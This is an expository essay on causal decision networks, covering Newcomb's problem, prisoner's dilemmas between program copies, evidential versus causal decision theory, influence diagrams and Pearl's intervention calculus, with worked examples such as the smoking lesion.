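# Causal decision networks and how they represent interventions and correlated choices

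## Decision nodes, causal graphs and two test problems (1969 to 1993)

A causal decision network is a diagram for working out which of several options an agent should take. Its nodes stand for variables and its arrows for direct causal influence. The decision node stands for the agent's choice, and the utility node for how much the agent values the outcome. Closely related diagrams go by the names decision networks, causal influence diagrams and causal graphs. To evaluate an option, a modeller sets the decision node to that option from outside the model, leaves unchanged everything that the choice does not cause, and computes the expected utility.

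This method is uncontroversial for most decisions, but it becomes contentious when a choice is evidence about something it does not cause. Suppose someone has already predicted the agent's choice, or a second copy of the agent's program faces the same choice on another machine. The prediction and the copy's act will probably match the agent's choice, but that choice causes neither. Such decisions are called Newcomblike problems. Philosophers have argued since 1969 over whether a rational agent should take this correlation into account when weighing its options, and people face the same question when they decide which arrows to draw in a causal graph.

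### Newcomb's problem

The physicist William Newcomb invented Newcomb's problem, which the textbook chapter *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* dates to 1960. Nozick (1969) first published it, in *Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice*. An agent faces a transparent box that holds $1,000 and an opaque box that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take the opaque box alone ("one-boxing") or both boxes ("two-boxing"). Beforehand, a predictor forecast the choice and put the million in the opaque box if and only if it expected one-boxing. The agent knows all of this, and knows that the predictor has been right in 99% of past cases.

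| | Predictor expected one-boxing | Predictor expected two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| Take the opaque box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

In Nozick's version, the predictor had never, to the agent's knowledge, made a mistake. The 99% version appears in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023).

Two respectable rules give opposite answers. Under the dominance rule, an agent should take an act that does better in every column of the table, and two-boxing does better by $1,000 in both columns. The expected-utility rule, in the form most philosophers knew in 1969, weights each outcome by its probability given the act. With a 99% accurate predictor, this makes one-boxing worth $990,000 and two-boxing $11,000.

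A case where dominance reasoning misleads shows why the rules disagree. A student reasons that studying is wasted effort whether she is going to pass her exam or fail it, so she should not study. Her table has "pass" and "fail" as its columns, but studying changes which column she is likely to end up in. Dominance reasoning is safe only when the columns are independent of the acts. *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* points out that this could mean probabilistic independence, where learning which act the agent performs leaves the columns' probabilities unchanged, or causal independence, where the act has no influence on the columns. The student's columns are independent in neither sense, while those in Newcomb's problem are causally but not probabilistically independent of the act. The two-boxer therefore repeats the student's error if dominance reasoning requires probabilistic independence,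 but makes no error if it requires only causal independence.

One-boxers point out that nearly everyone who took one box left with a million, nearly everyone who took both left with a thousand, and the agent by stipulation wants only money. Two-boxers reply that the one-boxers were rich before they chose. In the chapter's analogy, people who fly business class are richer than people who fly economy, but nobody should infer that buying an expensive ticket would make them rich. Two-boxers also have an argument from advice. A friend who has seen inside the opaque box and wants the agent to do well would signal "take both" whether the box is empty or full, so the agent knows what the advice would be without receiving it.

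This second argument seems harder to dismiss, because it exposes an oddity in one-boxing based on conditional probabilities. Suppose the predictor threatens to reveal the contents of the box before the choice unless the agent pays 100,000. An agent who learns what is in the box will take both boxes either way, which is strong evidence that the box is empty. An agent who goes by conditional probabilities will therefore pay not to know. Two-boxers are in an awkward position too. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*, many of them concede that an agent who saw the problem coming would do well to cultivate a disposition to one-box. They hold that acquiring the disposition is rational but the act it leads to is not. The chapter reports no consensus after more than fifty years.

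### The prisoner's dilemma between copies

In a prisoner's dilemma, two players who cannot communicate each choose to cooperate or defect. Each pair below lists the row player's payoff, then the column player's.

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| Defect | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

A player earns one unit more by defecting, whatever the other player does, yet two defectors get 1 each while two cooperators get 2 each. If the players are identical deterministic agents, the two outcomes in which they act differently cannot occur. In the version that MacDermott and colleagues use, each player can see that the opponent has the same source code and knows that this code produces the same behaviour in both, but can find out what that behaviour is only by deciding. The players are still causally isolated, so neither can cause the other to cooperate.

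Lewis (1979), in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem*, argued that the prisoners' dilemma is two Newcomb problems side by side, one per prisoner. He first removes the dilemma's inessential details. Each prisoner can take a thousand dollars or leave it, and each might also receive a million. Nothing a prisoner does now affects whether he himself gets the million. He gets it if and only if the other prisoner leaves the thousand. So far, only this last condition distinguishes the game from Newcomb's problem, where the agent gets the million if and only if someone has predicted that he will leave the thousand.

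Lewis then broadened what counts as a prediction. A prediction can come after the choice, as long as the choice does not affect it. Nobody needs to form a belief about the choice either; an automatic process is enough if its result *could* support a prediction. The best such process is a simulation, in which someone puts a replica of the agent in a replica of the agent's situation and watches what it does. The replica might be an atom-for-atom duplicate, a pattern of bits in a computer, or a less exact copy. For a prisoner, the most readily available replica is the other prisoner, who is in the same situation. If the other prisoner serves as the replica, the two conditions for receiving the million are the same.

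An ordinary accomplice is a poor replica, and one might think that this spoils the comparison. Lewis answered with a calculation of how good a replica has to be. Let *a* be the agent's confidence that the process predicts correctly given that he takes the thousand, let *b* be his confidence that it does so given that he leaves it, and let *r* be the thousand divided by the million. Counting in millions, leaving the thousand has a conditional expected value of *b*, while taking it has a value of (1 − *a*) + *r*. Leaving it comes out ahead when

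(*a* + *b*) / 2 > (1 + *r*) / 2

which is 0.5005 if value is proportional to money. A predictor that barely beats a coin is enough to set the two rules at odds. The same formula applies to the payoffs in the table of cooperation and defection, because there too each player's payoff is a sum: defecting adds 1 and the other player's cooperation adds 2. That makes *r* one half and the threshold 0.75, which two copies of one program clear easily.

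Not every prisoner's dilemma has this additive form. In the prison-sentence version in *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, confessing saves three years if the partner confesses but only one if the partner stays silent, so the gain is not a fixed amount like the thousand in Newcomb's problem. Conditional expectation and dominance still conflict. If a prisoner is 80% confident that the partner will make the same choice, the expected sentence is 2.4 years given silence and 4 years given confession, yet confessing brings a shorter sentence whatever the partner does.

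Lewis thought it rational to take the thousand however reliable the predictor, and to defect however alike the prisoners, because in each case the agent's choice doesn't affect whether they get the million. People who want copies to cooperate often cite the equivalence, although Lewis drew the opposite conclusion. He used it to argue that if someone one-boxes for a good enough predictor, consistency requires them to cooperate with a similar enough partner. He also thought the equivalence answered the complaint that Newcomb's problem is too fantastic to matter, because prisoner's dilemmas are "deplorably common in real life".

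### Evidential and causal decision theory

Each camp has a theory that supports its verdict. Under evidential decision theory (EDT), an agent should choose the act with the highest expected utility conditional on that act. Conditioning on an act means updating one's probabilities as if one had learned that the act takes place, which changes beliefs about the act's causes as well as its effects. Under causal decision theory (CDT), an agent should weigh outcomes by what the act would bring about. In graph terms, a CDT agent picks the act with the highest expected utility under an intervention that sets the act. The philosophers who founded CDT did not use graphs, so they needed another way to say what an act would bring about.

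The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces the first proposal to a letter that Robert Stalnaker wrote to Lewis in 1972. EDT uses the probability of a state given an act. Stalnaker suggested instead using the probability of the conditional "if the agent were to do A, state S would obtain." Allan Gibbard and William Harper developed the idea in 1978. Dorst's *Counterfactuals and Causal Decision Theory* presents their definition, on which a state is causally independent of the choice between A and B when it would obtain under A if and only if it would obtain under B. The contents of the opaque box meet that definition, so on this approach the million is equally probable whether the agent takes one box or both.

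Conditionals bring a difficulty of their own. Take an agent who is considering whether to flip a coin. It may not be true that the coin would land heads if the agent flipped it, and it may not be true that it would land tails either, in which case the probabilities of the two conditionals need not add up to one. Brian Skyrms (in 1980) and Lewis (in 1981) avoided the problem by building the causal facts into the states themselves. Lewis's version uses what he called dependency hypotheses. A dependency hypothesis spells out completely, for everything that matters to the agent, whether the agent's present acts would make a difference to it and what difference each act would make. If K₁, K₂ and so on are the dependency hypotheses, P is the agent's probability and U the agent's utility, then

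EU(A) = Σᵢ P(Kᵢ) · U(Kᵢ & A)

and a rational agent picks the act A for which this sum is greatest. The coin no longer causes trouble, because a hypothesis can specify chances. Lewis denied that each act always has one definite outcome that would follow, but accepted that each has definite chances of outcomes, as Gallow explains in *Counterfactual Decision Theory Is Causal Decision Theory*.

A smoker's decision whether to continue or quit illustrates the formula. In *Decision-Theoretic Foundations for Causal Reasoning*, Heckerman and Shachter (1994) list four possible states of the world for this decision. They were working from the statistician Leonard Savage's notion of a state of the world, not from Lewis, but the four states serve as a simple set of dependency hypotheses. Under hypothesis 1, the smoker gets cancer by continuing and avoids it by quitting. Under hypothesis 2, the smoker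 stays healthy either way, and under hypothesis 3, the smoker gets cancer either way. Under hypothesis 4, the smoker gets cancer only by quitting.

Someone who thinks that smoking causes cancer gives a good deal of probability to hypothesis 1. Someone who instead believes the story tobacco companies once promoted, that smoking is harmless and a gene produces both the desire to smoke and the disease, gives all the probability to hypotheses 2 and 3. *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* assigns utilities of 1 to smoking without cancer, 0 to neither, −9 to smoking with cancer and −10 to cancer alone. Let *q* be the probability of hypothesis 3. By Lewis's formula, smoking is worth 1 − 10*q* and quitting is worth −10*q*, so smoking is better by 1 whatever the value of *q*. An EDT agent compares conditional expected utilities instead. If 80% of smokers and 20% of non-smokers get cancer, these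 are −7 for smoking and −2 for quitting, so the agent quits to avoid cancer, even though quitting does nothing to prevent it.

Lewis's formula differs from EDT's only in how it weights each hypothesis. Lewis uses P(Kᵢ), while an EDT agent would use P(Kᵢ | A). The agent may know that the act is evidence about which hypothesis is true, but under Lewis's rule that knowledge doesn't affect the comparison between acts. Lewis designed the rule to exclude the correlation with a predictor or a twin in this way, some years before anyone drew the calculation as a graph.

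### Causal graphs

A directed acyclic graph consists of nodes and arrows between them, with no path that follows the arrows from a node back to itself. The parents of a node are the nodes whose arrows point straight into it. A Bayesian network is a graph of this kind together with a joint probability distribution over its variables that factorises in the following way:

Pr(V₁, …, Vₙ) = Pr(V₁ | parents of V₁) × … × Pr(Vₙ | parents of Vₙ)

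Each variable needs only a table of its probabilities given its parents. The joint distribution of ten yes-or-no variables has 1,023 free numbers, but 40 are enough if no variable has more than two parents.

The tobacco companies' story gives a network with three nodes:

Smoking ← Gene → Cancer

Suppose that half the population carries the gene, that 80% of carriers and 20% of non-carriers smoke, and that all carriers and no one else get cancer. The probability that a person carries the gene, smokes and gets cancer is then 0.5 × 0.8 × 1 = 0.4. Half the population smokes, so 80% of smokers get cancer. The same arithmetic gives 20% for non-smokers, and these are the figures that the EDT agent used. The gene fully accounts for this strong correlation between smoking and cancer, because smokers and non-smokers are equally likely to get cancer among carriers, and also among non-carriers.

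So far the arrows carry no causal meaning. The chain Smoking → Gene → Cancer factorises the same distribution, even though smoking does not alter the genes a person was born with. The framework of the computer scientist Judea Pearl, as Heckerman and Shachter describe it, adds the assumption that a variable's parents are its direct causes. The graph then supports claims about what would happen if someone acted on a variable, as well as claims about which variables are associated. Under that reading the chain is false, and the graph with the gene at the top is true if the tobacco companies are right, but no amount of passively collected data on the three variables could tell the two graphs apart.

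The causal Markov condition connects the two readings. It is the assumption that, given its direct causes, a variable is independent of everything it does not cause. Given the gene, for instance, cancer is independent of smoking. It follows from the condition that if two variables are correlated, either one causes the other or they have a common cause in the graph.

The correlations in both test problems seem to have a common cause. The agent's choice does not cause the prediction, nor does the prediction, which the agent never sees, cause the choice. MacDermott and colleagues therefore add a node for the agent's predisposition as a cause of both. For the twins, they draw the shared source code as the common cause of what each copy does. These graphs seem to show correctly how the correlations arise, but a difficulty appears when one of the nodes has to represent an agent's decision.

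### Influence diagrams

Decision analysts had meanwhile developed a graph with a node for decisions, for practical reasons. Their older tool was the tree, in which every branching represents an act or an uncertain event. Howard and Matheson (2005) explain in *Influence Diagrams* that the analyst finds the probability of a path through a tree by multiplying the probabilities along its branches. A tree for three uncertain quantities needs a separate set of branches for the third quantity at every combination of the first two, so trees quickly become too large to manage as quantities are added.

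The replacement came out of a defence contract. In June 1974 the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency hired the Stanford Research Institute, for $155,000, to write software for decision analysis, with James Matheson as principal investigator and Allen Miller as project scientist, according to the institute's report *Software Development for Decision Analysis*. Miller, Matheson, Ronald Howard, Miley Merkhofer and Thomas Rice wrote another report under the contract in 1976, *Development of Automated Aids for Decision Analysis*, which Howard and Matheson cite in *Influence Diagrams*. In *Influence Diagram Retrospective*, Howard and Matheson (2005) date the invention of influence diagrams to the mid-1970s. Their best-known account of it circulated as a 1981 technical report. Horvitz (2005), in *From the Guest Editor*, recalls that interested readers had trouble finding that report, and he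 arranged its first journal publication 24 years after it was written.

An influence diagram is a directed acyclic graph with three kinds of node. Chance nodes, usually round, stand for uncertain variables, and each has a table of probabilities given its parents. Decision nodes, usually square, stand for variables that the decision-maker controls. A utility node, often a diamond, gives the utility of each combination of its parents' values. An arrow into a chance node means that the variable at its tail is relevant to the probabilities of the variable at its head. An arrow into a decision node means that the decision-maker will know the value of the variable at its tail when deciding.

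The student with the exam provides a diagram with one node of each sort.

Study → Pass, Study → Utility, Pass → Utility

She thinks that she has a 90% chance of passing if she studies and a 20% chance if she does not. Her utilities, in *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, are 1 for studying and passing, −8 for studying and failing, 5 for passing without study and −2 for failing without study. To solve the diagram, set the decision node to each of its values in turn, look up the probabilities of the chance node for that value, and average the utilities:

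- Study: 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−8) = 0.1
- Don't study: 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × (−2) = −0.6

She should study. EDT and CDT agents get the same numbers, because her choice bears on the exam result only by affecting it.

A bet on a coin shows how an arrow can represent information. The chance node is the flip of a fair coin, the decision node is a bet on heads or tails, and the payoff depends on both. With no arrow from coin to bet, the decision-maker wins half the time whatever the bet. Adding the arrow means that the decision-maker sees the coin before betting. The decision-maker now chooses a decision rule, which is a function from observations to actions. The four possible rules are to always bet heads, always bet tails, bet on the side showing, or bet on the other side. Betting on the side showing wins every time. Under that rule, the bet and the coin are perfectly correlated, although the bet has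 no effect on the coin.

### A node without a probability distribution

In a Bayesian network every node has a probability distribution. In an influence diagram the decision nodes have none. What the diagram defines is a distribution over the chance variables for each setting of the decisions:

Pr(x₁, …, xₙ | D) = Pr(x₁ | parents of x₁) × … × Pr(xₙ | parents of xₙ)

A decision analyst does not need a forecast of the client's choice, because the analyst's job is to say how good each choice would be. But leaving the forecast out limits what the diagram can represent. A chance variable can vary with a decision only if it lies downstream of the decision, or if the agent observes it (or something that carries information about it) and acts on the observation.

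Heckerman and Shachter turned the restriction into a theorem. They call a variable unresponsive to a decision if, in every possible state of the world, it would have the same value whichever act the agent chose. They then prove that an unresponsive variable is probabilistically independent of the decision. The final step of the proof is that one can learn about such a variable by observing the state of the world but not by observing the decision. That is unobjectionable in an ordinary consultation, but it is the point in dispute in Newcomb's problem, where the contents of the box are unresponsive to the choice and yet an observer who learned the choice would learn a good deal about them. Heckerman and Shachter also hold that nothing can cause a decision variable, because it is under the decision-maker's control, which rules out a common cause of the choice and the contents.

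The effect shows when one tries to draw the problem. The simplest drawing has no arrow between choice and prediction:

Choice → Money ← Prediction

All the arrows in this diagram are causal and correct, but it misrepresents the predictor. Let *p* be the probability that the predictor expected one-boxing, which in this diagram must be the same for both choices. Then the prediction is correct with probability *p* if the agent one-boxes and 1 − *p* if the agent two-boxes, and the average of the two is one half for every value of *p*. Lewis put the threshold for a conflict at 0.5005, so the diagram cannot represent a 99% predictor, or even one good enough to make the problem interesting. A two-boxer may be content with the answer the diagram yields, but the diagram omits the predictor's stated accuracy.

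The obvious repair adds an arrow:

Choice → Prediction → Money, Choice → Money

The table for the prediction can now hold the right numbers, 99% for a forecast of one-boxing if the agent one-boxes and 1% if not. But the new arrow is false as a causal claim, because it implies that an agent who switched from two boxes to one would change a forecast the predictor had already made. One could keep the arrow and give up the causal reading. The early influence diagrams allow this, since their arrows into chance nodes express relevance, a word Howard had come to use by 2004, according to a book appendix also titled *Influence Diagrams*. An evidential decision theorist can calculate with such a diagram, but it is then no longer a causal graph and does not show what the agent's act would change.

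Reversing the arrow so that it runs from prediction to choice does not help. In an influence diagram, that arrow means the agent sees the prediction before choosing, which changes the problem to one where both boxes are transparent. Read causally, it means that tampering with the prediction would change the choice, which is false in the original problem. The modeller also cannot make a predisposition the parent of both nodes, as the common-cause story suggests, because an arrow from the predisposition into the decision node would mean that the agent knows its own predisposition when it decides. The same rule excludes an arrow from the twins' shared source code into their decisions, because knowing the code in the relevant sense would mean already knowing its output.

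MacDermott and colleagues drop the rule. They still draw the choice as a square but give it a probability distribution like any other node, so a predisposition can be an ordinary cause of it. The diagram can then show the true causal structure, including the 99% figure. The modeller now faces a question that did not arise with influence diagrams, which is whether to evaluate an option by leaving the arrow into the choice in place and conditioning on the choice, or by cutting the arrow with an intervention, written do(choice).

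## How an intervention on a decision node is calculated (1993 to 2000)

The technique for cutting an arrow came from research on how to draw causal conclusions from data, not from the debate over Newcomb's problem. Suppose that patients who take a certain drug live longer than patients who don't. The drug may work, or healthier patients may be more inclined to take it. A health authority considering giving the drug to everyone needs to know how long patients would live if someone else decided who took it, and the records alone do not contain that figure. Peter Spirtes, Clark Glymour and Richard Scheines showed how to compute such a figure from a causal graph in their 1993 book *Causation, Prediction, and Search*. Pearl developed a closely related method in papers published in 1993 and 1995 and a book published in 2000.

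### The truncated factorisation

The joint distribution of a causal graph is a product with one factor for each variable, namely the variable's probability given its parents. The intervention do(A = a) removes the factor for A and puts the value a wherever A appears as a parent of something else:

Pr(v₁, …, vₙ | do(A = a)) = the product of Pr(vᵢ | parents of Vᵢ) over every variable except A, with A = a

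Combinations in which A has any other value get probability zero. This formula is the truncated factorisation. It leaves out the factor Pr(a | parents of A), which describes how A's causes influence A, and this amounts to deleting the arrows into A while keeping the arrows out of it. The formula also assumes that the intervention leaves every other variable's conditional probability table unchanged.

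Conditioning on A = a starts from the same joint distribution, discards the cases where A is not a, and divides the probability of each remaining case by Pr(a), which is the same for all of them. An intervention discards the same cases but divides by Pr(a | parents of A), which is larger for cases in which A's causes favoured a. This gives those causes the probabilities they had in the original distribution. If A has no parents, the two divisors are equal, so conditioning and intervening give the same result.

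The right-hand side of the truncated factorisation is also the formula for an influence diagram, so an intervention turns a node with an ordinary distribution into a decision node. The modeller can keep the causes of the choice in the graph and delete their arrows into the decision node only when evaluating an option.

### The same operation in equations

Pearl usually worked with structural equations, in which each variable is a function of its parents and a random error term that stands for all its other causes. Schenone (2017), in *Causality*, gives an example about a person's ability, education and lifetime earnings:

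Ability = α
Education = 2 × Ability + ε
Earnings = 1,000 × Ability + 2,000 × Education + 5λ

The error terms α, ε and λ are independent, and α and ε are spread evenly between 0 and 1. An intervention on education deletes the second equation and replaces "Education" in the third with the chosen number.

The two operations give different results in this example. People whose education happens to be 1 have an average ability of 0.25, and those whose education happens to be 2 have an average ability of 0.75. The second group therefore earns 2,500 more on average, with 2,000 from education and 500 from ability. If an intervention raised a person's education from 1 to 2, their ability would not change, so their expected earnings would rise by only 2,000.

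In Pearl's early papers, as Heckerman and Shachter describe them, the intervention is a variable in the model. Each ordinary variable is paired with an intervention variable, which has one setting for each value it can force and an "idle" setting that does nothing. When the intervention variable for education is idle, education depends on ability and chance as usual. At any other setting, education takes the forced value regardless of the person's ability.

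Unlike equations in ordinary algebra, these have a direction, because the right-hand side determines the left. Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, therefore writes them with the assignment sign used in programming. Solving the second equation for ability would give a true statement about the numbers, but a modeller who then applied the deletion and substitution to the rearranged equations would conclude that schooling changes innate ability.

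### The causal decision rule

Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, use Pearl's operator to state CDT in one line, although their paper argues for a rival theory. If O stands for what the agent has observed and o for the value it observed, a CDT agent chooses the act a that maximises

E[U | do(A = a), O = o]

An EDT agent maximises E[U | A = a, O = o]. EDT and CDT agents both condition on their observations and may draw conclusions from them about the past. They differ only in how they treat the act.

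The rule is Lewis's formula in another notation. When the agent has observed nothing, the truncated factorisation gives

E[U | do(A = a)] = Σ Pr(k) · E[U | A = a, k]

where k runs over the possible values of A's parents. Each k does part of the work of a dependency hypothesis, and its weight is again the same for every act. Yudkowsky and Soares add that the graph is a convenience. Any version of CDT that treats the choice as causally independent of the prediction will give the same advice in Newcomb's problem, whether or not its adherents accept Pearl's account of causation.

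### The smoking lesion

Decision theorists discuss the tobacco companies' story, with a lesion in place of the gene, as the smoking lesion problem, which Yudkowsky and Soares credit to Skyrms. With a utility node added, the graph is:

Smoking ← Lesion → Cancer, Smoking → Utility ← Cancer

Suppose half the population has the lesion. Among people with the lesion, 80% smoke and 60% get cancer. Among those without it, 20% smoke and 10% get cancer. The agent values smoking at +10 and cancer at −100.

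A population of 1,000 includes 500 smokers, of whom 400 have the lesion and 100 don't. Cancer develops in 240 of the 400 and 10 of the 100, so the risk among smokers is 250 in 500, or 0.5. Of the 500 non-smokers, 100 have the lesion and 400 don't. Cancer develops in 60 of the 100 and 40 of the 400, so the risk among non-smokers is 100 in 500, or 0.2.

For the intervention, delete the factor Pr(smoking | lesion). What remains is

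Pr(cancer | do(smoke)) = 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.35

If a government made all 1,000 people smoke, 500 would still have the lesion and 350 would get cancer. If it stopped all 1,000 from smoking, 350 would still get cancer.

| | Probability of lesion | Probability of cancer | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditioning on smoking | 0.8 | 0.5 | −40 |
| Conditioning on not smoking | 0.2 | 0.2 | −20 |
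| do(smoke) | 0.5 | 0.35 | −25 |
| do(don't smoke) | 0.5 | 0.35 | −35 |

So an EDT agent who uses these figures abstains, while a CDT agent smokes. The CDT agent values smoking 10 more than abstaining because of the pleasure it gives, and this difference would be the same however common the lesion were.

Suppose smoking also adds 20 percentage points to anyone's risk of cancer, so the network now has an arrow from Smoking to Cancer. The risk rises to 0.7 among smokers and stays at 0.2 among non-smokers. Intervening to make someone smoke gives a risk of 0.55, and intervening to make them abstain gives 0.35. Of the 50-point difference between smokers and non-smokers, the intervention keeps the 20 points that smoking causes and drops the 30 that come from the lesion. Smoking is now worth −45 and abstaining −35, so the CDT agent abstains too.

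The original example is a weaker argument against EDT than it looks. Its arithmetic applies to an agent only if her own act is as good a sign of the lesion as a stranger's would be. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that nobody would smoke in a population of EDT agents, so there would be no correlation between smoking and the lesion. Sjölander reaches a similar conclusion from the equations. If an agent's theory and beliefs determine whether she smokes, and the lesion affects neither, then the lesion doesn't influence her choice. For the lesion to influence smoking, the population must therefore contain people who follow neither EDT nor CDT.

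In the 1980s the philosopher Ellery Eells offered another response on behalf of EDT, the "tickle defence". If the lesion works by producing a craving, an agent can notice the craving before she decides, so it belongs among her observations O. If the craving is also a sure sign of the lesion, an agent who feels it has a 0.6 risk of cancer whether or not she smokes, and one who doesn't has a 0.1 risk either way. Conditioning and intervening then agree, and both recommend smoking. For them to disagree, the problem has to stipulate that the agent cannot tell what she herself wants. Yudkowsky and Soares think the dilemma is so contrived that philosophers should abandon it, though it remains a good exercise in the calculation.

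### Newcomb's problem on a causal graph

Newcomb's problem is harder to dismiss, since the stipulated predictor is reliable about the very agent who is deciding. Yudkowsky and Soares draw it with a predisposition as the common cause of choice and prediction:

Choice ← Predisposition → Prediction → Opaque box

The money depends on the choice and the box. In the version they calculate, the predisposition always matches the choice and the predictor reads it correctly 99% of the time.

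Conditioning on one-boxing makes a one-boxing predisposition certain, and so a full box 99% probable. The expected payoff is 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000. Conditioning on two-boxing gives 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000. (Yudkowsky and Soares print $999,000 for the first figure, which is evidently a slip, because they later value the same gamble at $990,000.)

The intervention do(one-box) deletes the arrow from predisposition to choice, so the agent's probabilities for the predisposition, the prediction and the contents of the box don't change. If *p* is the probability that the box is full, one-boxing is worth *p* × $1,000,000. Two-boxing is worth *p* × $1,001,000 + (1 − *p*) × $1,000, which simplifies to *p* × $1,000,000 + $1,000, or $1,000 more than one-boxing for every value of *p*.

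The size of *p* makes no difference to the advice, but it does depend on what the agent expects herself to do.

| Agent's confidence that she will one-box | *p* | do(one-box) | do(two-box) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near 0% | 0.01 | $10,000 | $11,000 |
| 50% | 0.50 | $500,000 | $501,000 |
| Near 100% | 0.99 | $990,000 | $991,000 |

An agent who knows she follows CDT should be in the top row, since she can foresee that she will two-box. Her value for two-boxing is then $11,000, the same as conditioning gives. An agent in the bottom row likewise gets the conditional value for one-boxing. The values match because setting a variable to the value it would have had anyway leaves every other variable unchanged, a property Sjölander calls consistency. EDT and CDT therefore agree on the value of the act the agent is going to perform and disagree only on the value of the alternative. For an agent who is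 going to two-box, EDT values one-boxing at $990,000 and CDT values it at $10,000.

Intervening has a technical advantage over conditioning when the agent is certain that she will two-box. One-boxing then has probability zero, so conditioning on it means dividing by zero, and an EDT agent cannot evaluate it. An intervention can be calculated without a probability for the act.

Near-certainty can also distort a conditional expectation. Yudkowsky and Soares give the example of an agent who may take either $1 or $100. Very rarely, a cosmic ray makes her do the opposite of what she would otherwise have done, and she then needs a hospital check-up that costs $1,000. If she is convinced that she will take the $1 unless a ray hits her, then taking the $100 would prove that one had. Conditioning therefore values the $100 at −$900, so she takes the $1, as she was convinced she would. An intervention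 deletes the arrow from the ray to the act, so the small probability of a ray is the same for both choices, and taking the $100 is worth $99 more than taking the $1.

The drawback of this method is that, once the arrow is gone, the prediction has the same probabilities whichever act the agent considers. The graph becomes the simple diagram with no connection between choice and prediction, which could not represent a 99% predictor. In the top row of the table, do(one-box) describes a situation in which the predictor is wrong 99 times in 100. Yudkowsky and Soares object that CDT agents imagine their act as uncorrelated with a prediction they know is reliable. They think CDT respects too few correlations and EDT respects too many.

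A causal decision theorist can fairly answer that the agent still believes the predictor is reliable, which is why her *p* is near 0.01. She doesn't expect to one-box and find the predictor mistaken. She uses the hypothetical case only to isolate what one-boxing would cause. Yudkowsky and Soares themselves say that such hypotheticals are tools for comparing options, not beliefs about the world. If so, the mismatch with the predictor's record is not in itself an error, and they have to argue instead that a different tool would serve the agent better.

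### Which correlations survive

Yudkowsky and Soares give the general rule that, under do(A = a), a correlation between the act and another variable remains if and only if the act causes that variable according to the graph. This is because, after the cut, every path from the act begins with an arrow leading away from it. If a path doesn't follow arrows all the way to the other variable, two arrows along it must point to the same variable, as the arrows from Choice and Opaque box both point to the money. Two causes of the same effect are not correlated merely because they share that effect. They can become correlated for someone who has observed the effect, but an agent cannot observe the result of her act before performing it.

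The rule also applies to copies of a program. The source code is the common cause of what each copy does, and the intervention cuts the arrow from the source code to the deciding copy's choice. If the other copy cooperates with probability *q*, the payoffs used earlier give an expected 2*q* for cooperating and 3*q* + (1 − *q*) = 2*q* + 1 for defecting, so defecting is better by 1 whatever *q* is. Conditioning on the choice instead gives 2 for cooperating and 1 for defecting, because perfect copies always make the same choice.

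It also makes the smoking lesion and Newcomb's problem the same problem. Yudkowsky and Soares show this with a version in which 99% of people with the lesion and 1% of people without it get cancer, smoking is worth $1,000 and surviving is worth $1,000,000. Renaming smoking as two-boxing, the lesion as a predisposition to two-box and survival as a full box makes the two sets of tables identical. They credit the observation to Gibbard and Harper. A CDT agent can use the same calculation, with the same numbers, for both problems. For someone who thinks that a predictor who has studied the agent differs in an important way from a lesion, this is a reason to suspect that the graph leaves something out.

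### Hidden common causes

Modellers often know or suspect that two variables have a common cause without being able to say what it is. They then draw an arrow with two heads:

Smoking ↔ Cancer

The intervention deletes every arrow that points into the act, including a double-headed arrow with one head there. This removes the correlation that the arrow represents, even though the graph no longer contains a lesion or a predisposition whose influence the intervention could remove.

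The equations give the same result. Sjölander assumes that all error terms are independent. If an unlisted factor influenced both smoking and cancer, it would be part of both error terms and make them dependent, so he names the factor W and adds it to the model as an ordinary cause of both variables. The intervention then deletes the equation for smoking, and W still influences cancer but no longer influences smoking. If the modeller leaves W unnamed, deleting the equation for smoking also removes its error term. The error term for cancer keeps its distribution, and its dependence on the deleted term no longer matters.

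In the original lesion story, a modeller who uses a two-headed arrow can do the calculation without including the lesion. Smoking has no effect on cancer, so the risk under either intervention is the risk in the whole population, 0.35. Likewise, in Newcomb's problem, the probability that the box is full under either intervention is *p*, the agent's overall probability that it is full.

A hidden cause is a bigger problem when the act also affects the outcome. In the modified story, 70% of smokers and 20% of non-smokers get cancer. If the lesion is hidden, these figures are consistent with smoking adding 20 points to the risk, but also with it adding the full 50-point difference. The probability of cancer under do(smoke) is 0.55 on the first assumption and 0.7 on the second. So even when the graph shows which arrows to cut, the data may not be enough to determine how strong the remaining ones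 are.

### Cause defined by what a decision can change

All these calculations assume that one can recognise an intervention. Heckerman and Shachter thought this circular, because recognising one requires already knowing what causes what. Their example is a gift of stolen money, offered to find out whether wealth makes a person happy. If the recipient doesn't care where the money came from, the gift is an intervention on wealth alone. A more typical recipient will be troubled by it, so the gift also affects happiness directly. Pearl took the notion of an intervention for granted, and Spirtes, Glymour and Scheines did the same with cause.

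Heckerman and Shachter define unresponsiveness and cause in terms of acts, states of the world and consequences. A variable x is unresponsive to a decision if it would have the same value whichever act the agent chose. It is unresponsive "in states limited by" a set of variables C if, in every possible state of the world, any two acts that give C the same values also give x the same value. The causes of x, relative to the decision, are a minimal set C for which this is true.

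In Heckerman and Shachter's main illustration, a doctor recommends for or against a treatment, the patient takes it or doesn't, and the patient recovers or doesn't. Each recommendation could lead to any of four outcomes, so there are sixteen conceivable states of the world. They rule out the four in which the recommendation affects whether the patient recovers but not whether the patient takes the treatment. In the other twelve, the recommendation can affect recovery only if it also affects whether the patient takes the treatment. Taking the treatment is therefore a cause of recovery relative to the doctor's decision.

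Unlike ordinary usage, Heckerman and Shachter's definition makes causation relative to a decision, so they consider the statement that sex causes breast cancer incomplete until one says which decision is meant. Someone may believe that a person's sex is a cause of breast cancer relative to imagined microsurgery on the chromosomes at conception, but not relative to an operation on the newborn. Heckerman and Shachter also prove that every cause of a variable, apart from the decisions themselves, must be something the decisions can change. The smoking lesion therefore causes nothing relative to the choice whether to smoke. To say that it causes cancer, one has to add a decision that could remove it, which may be purely imaginary.

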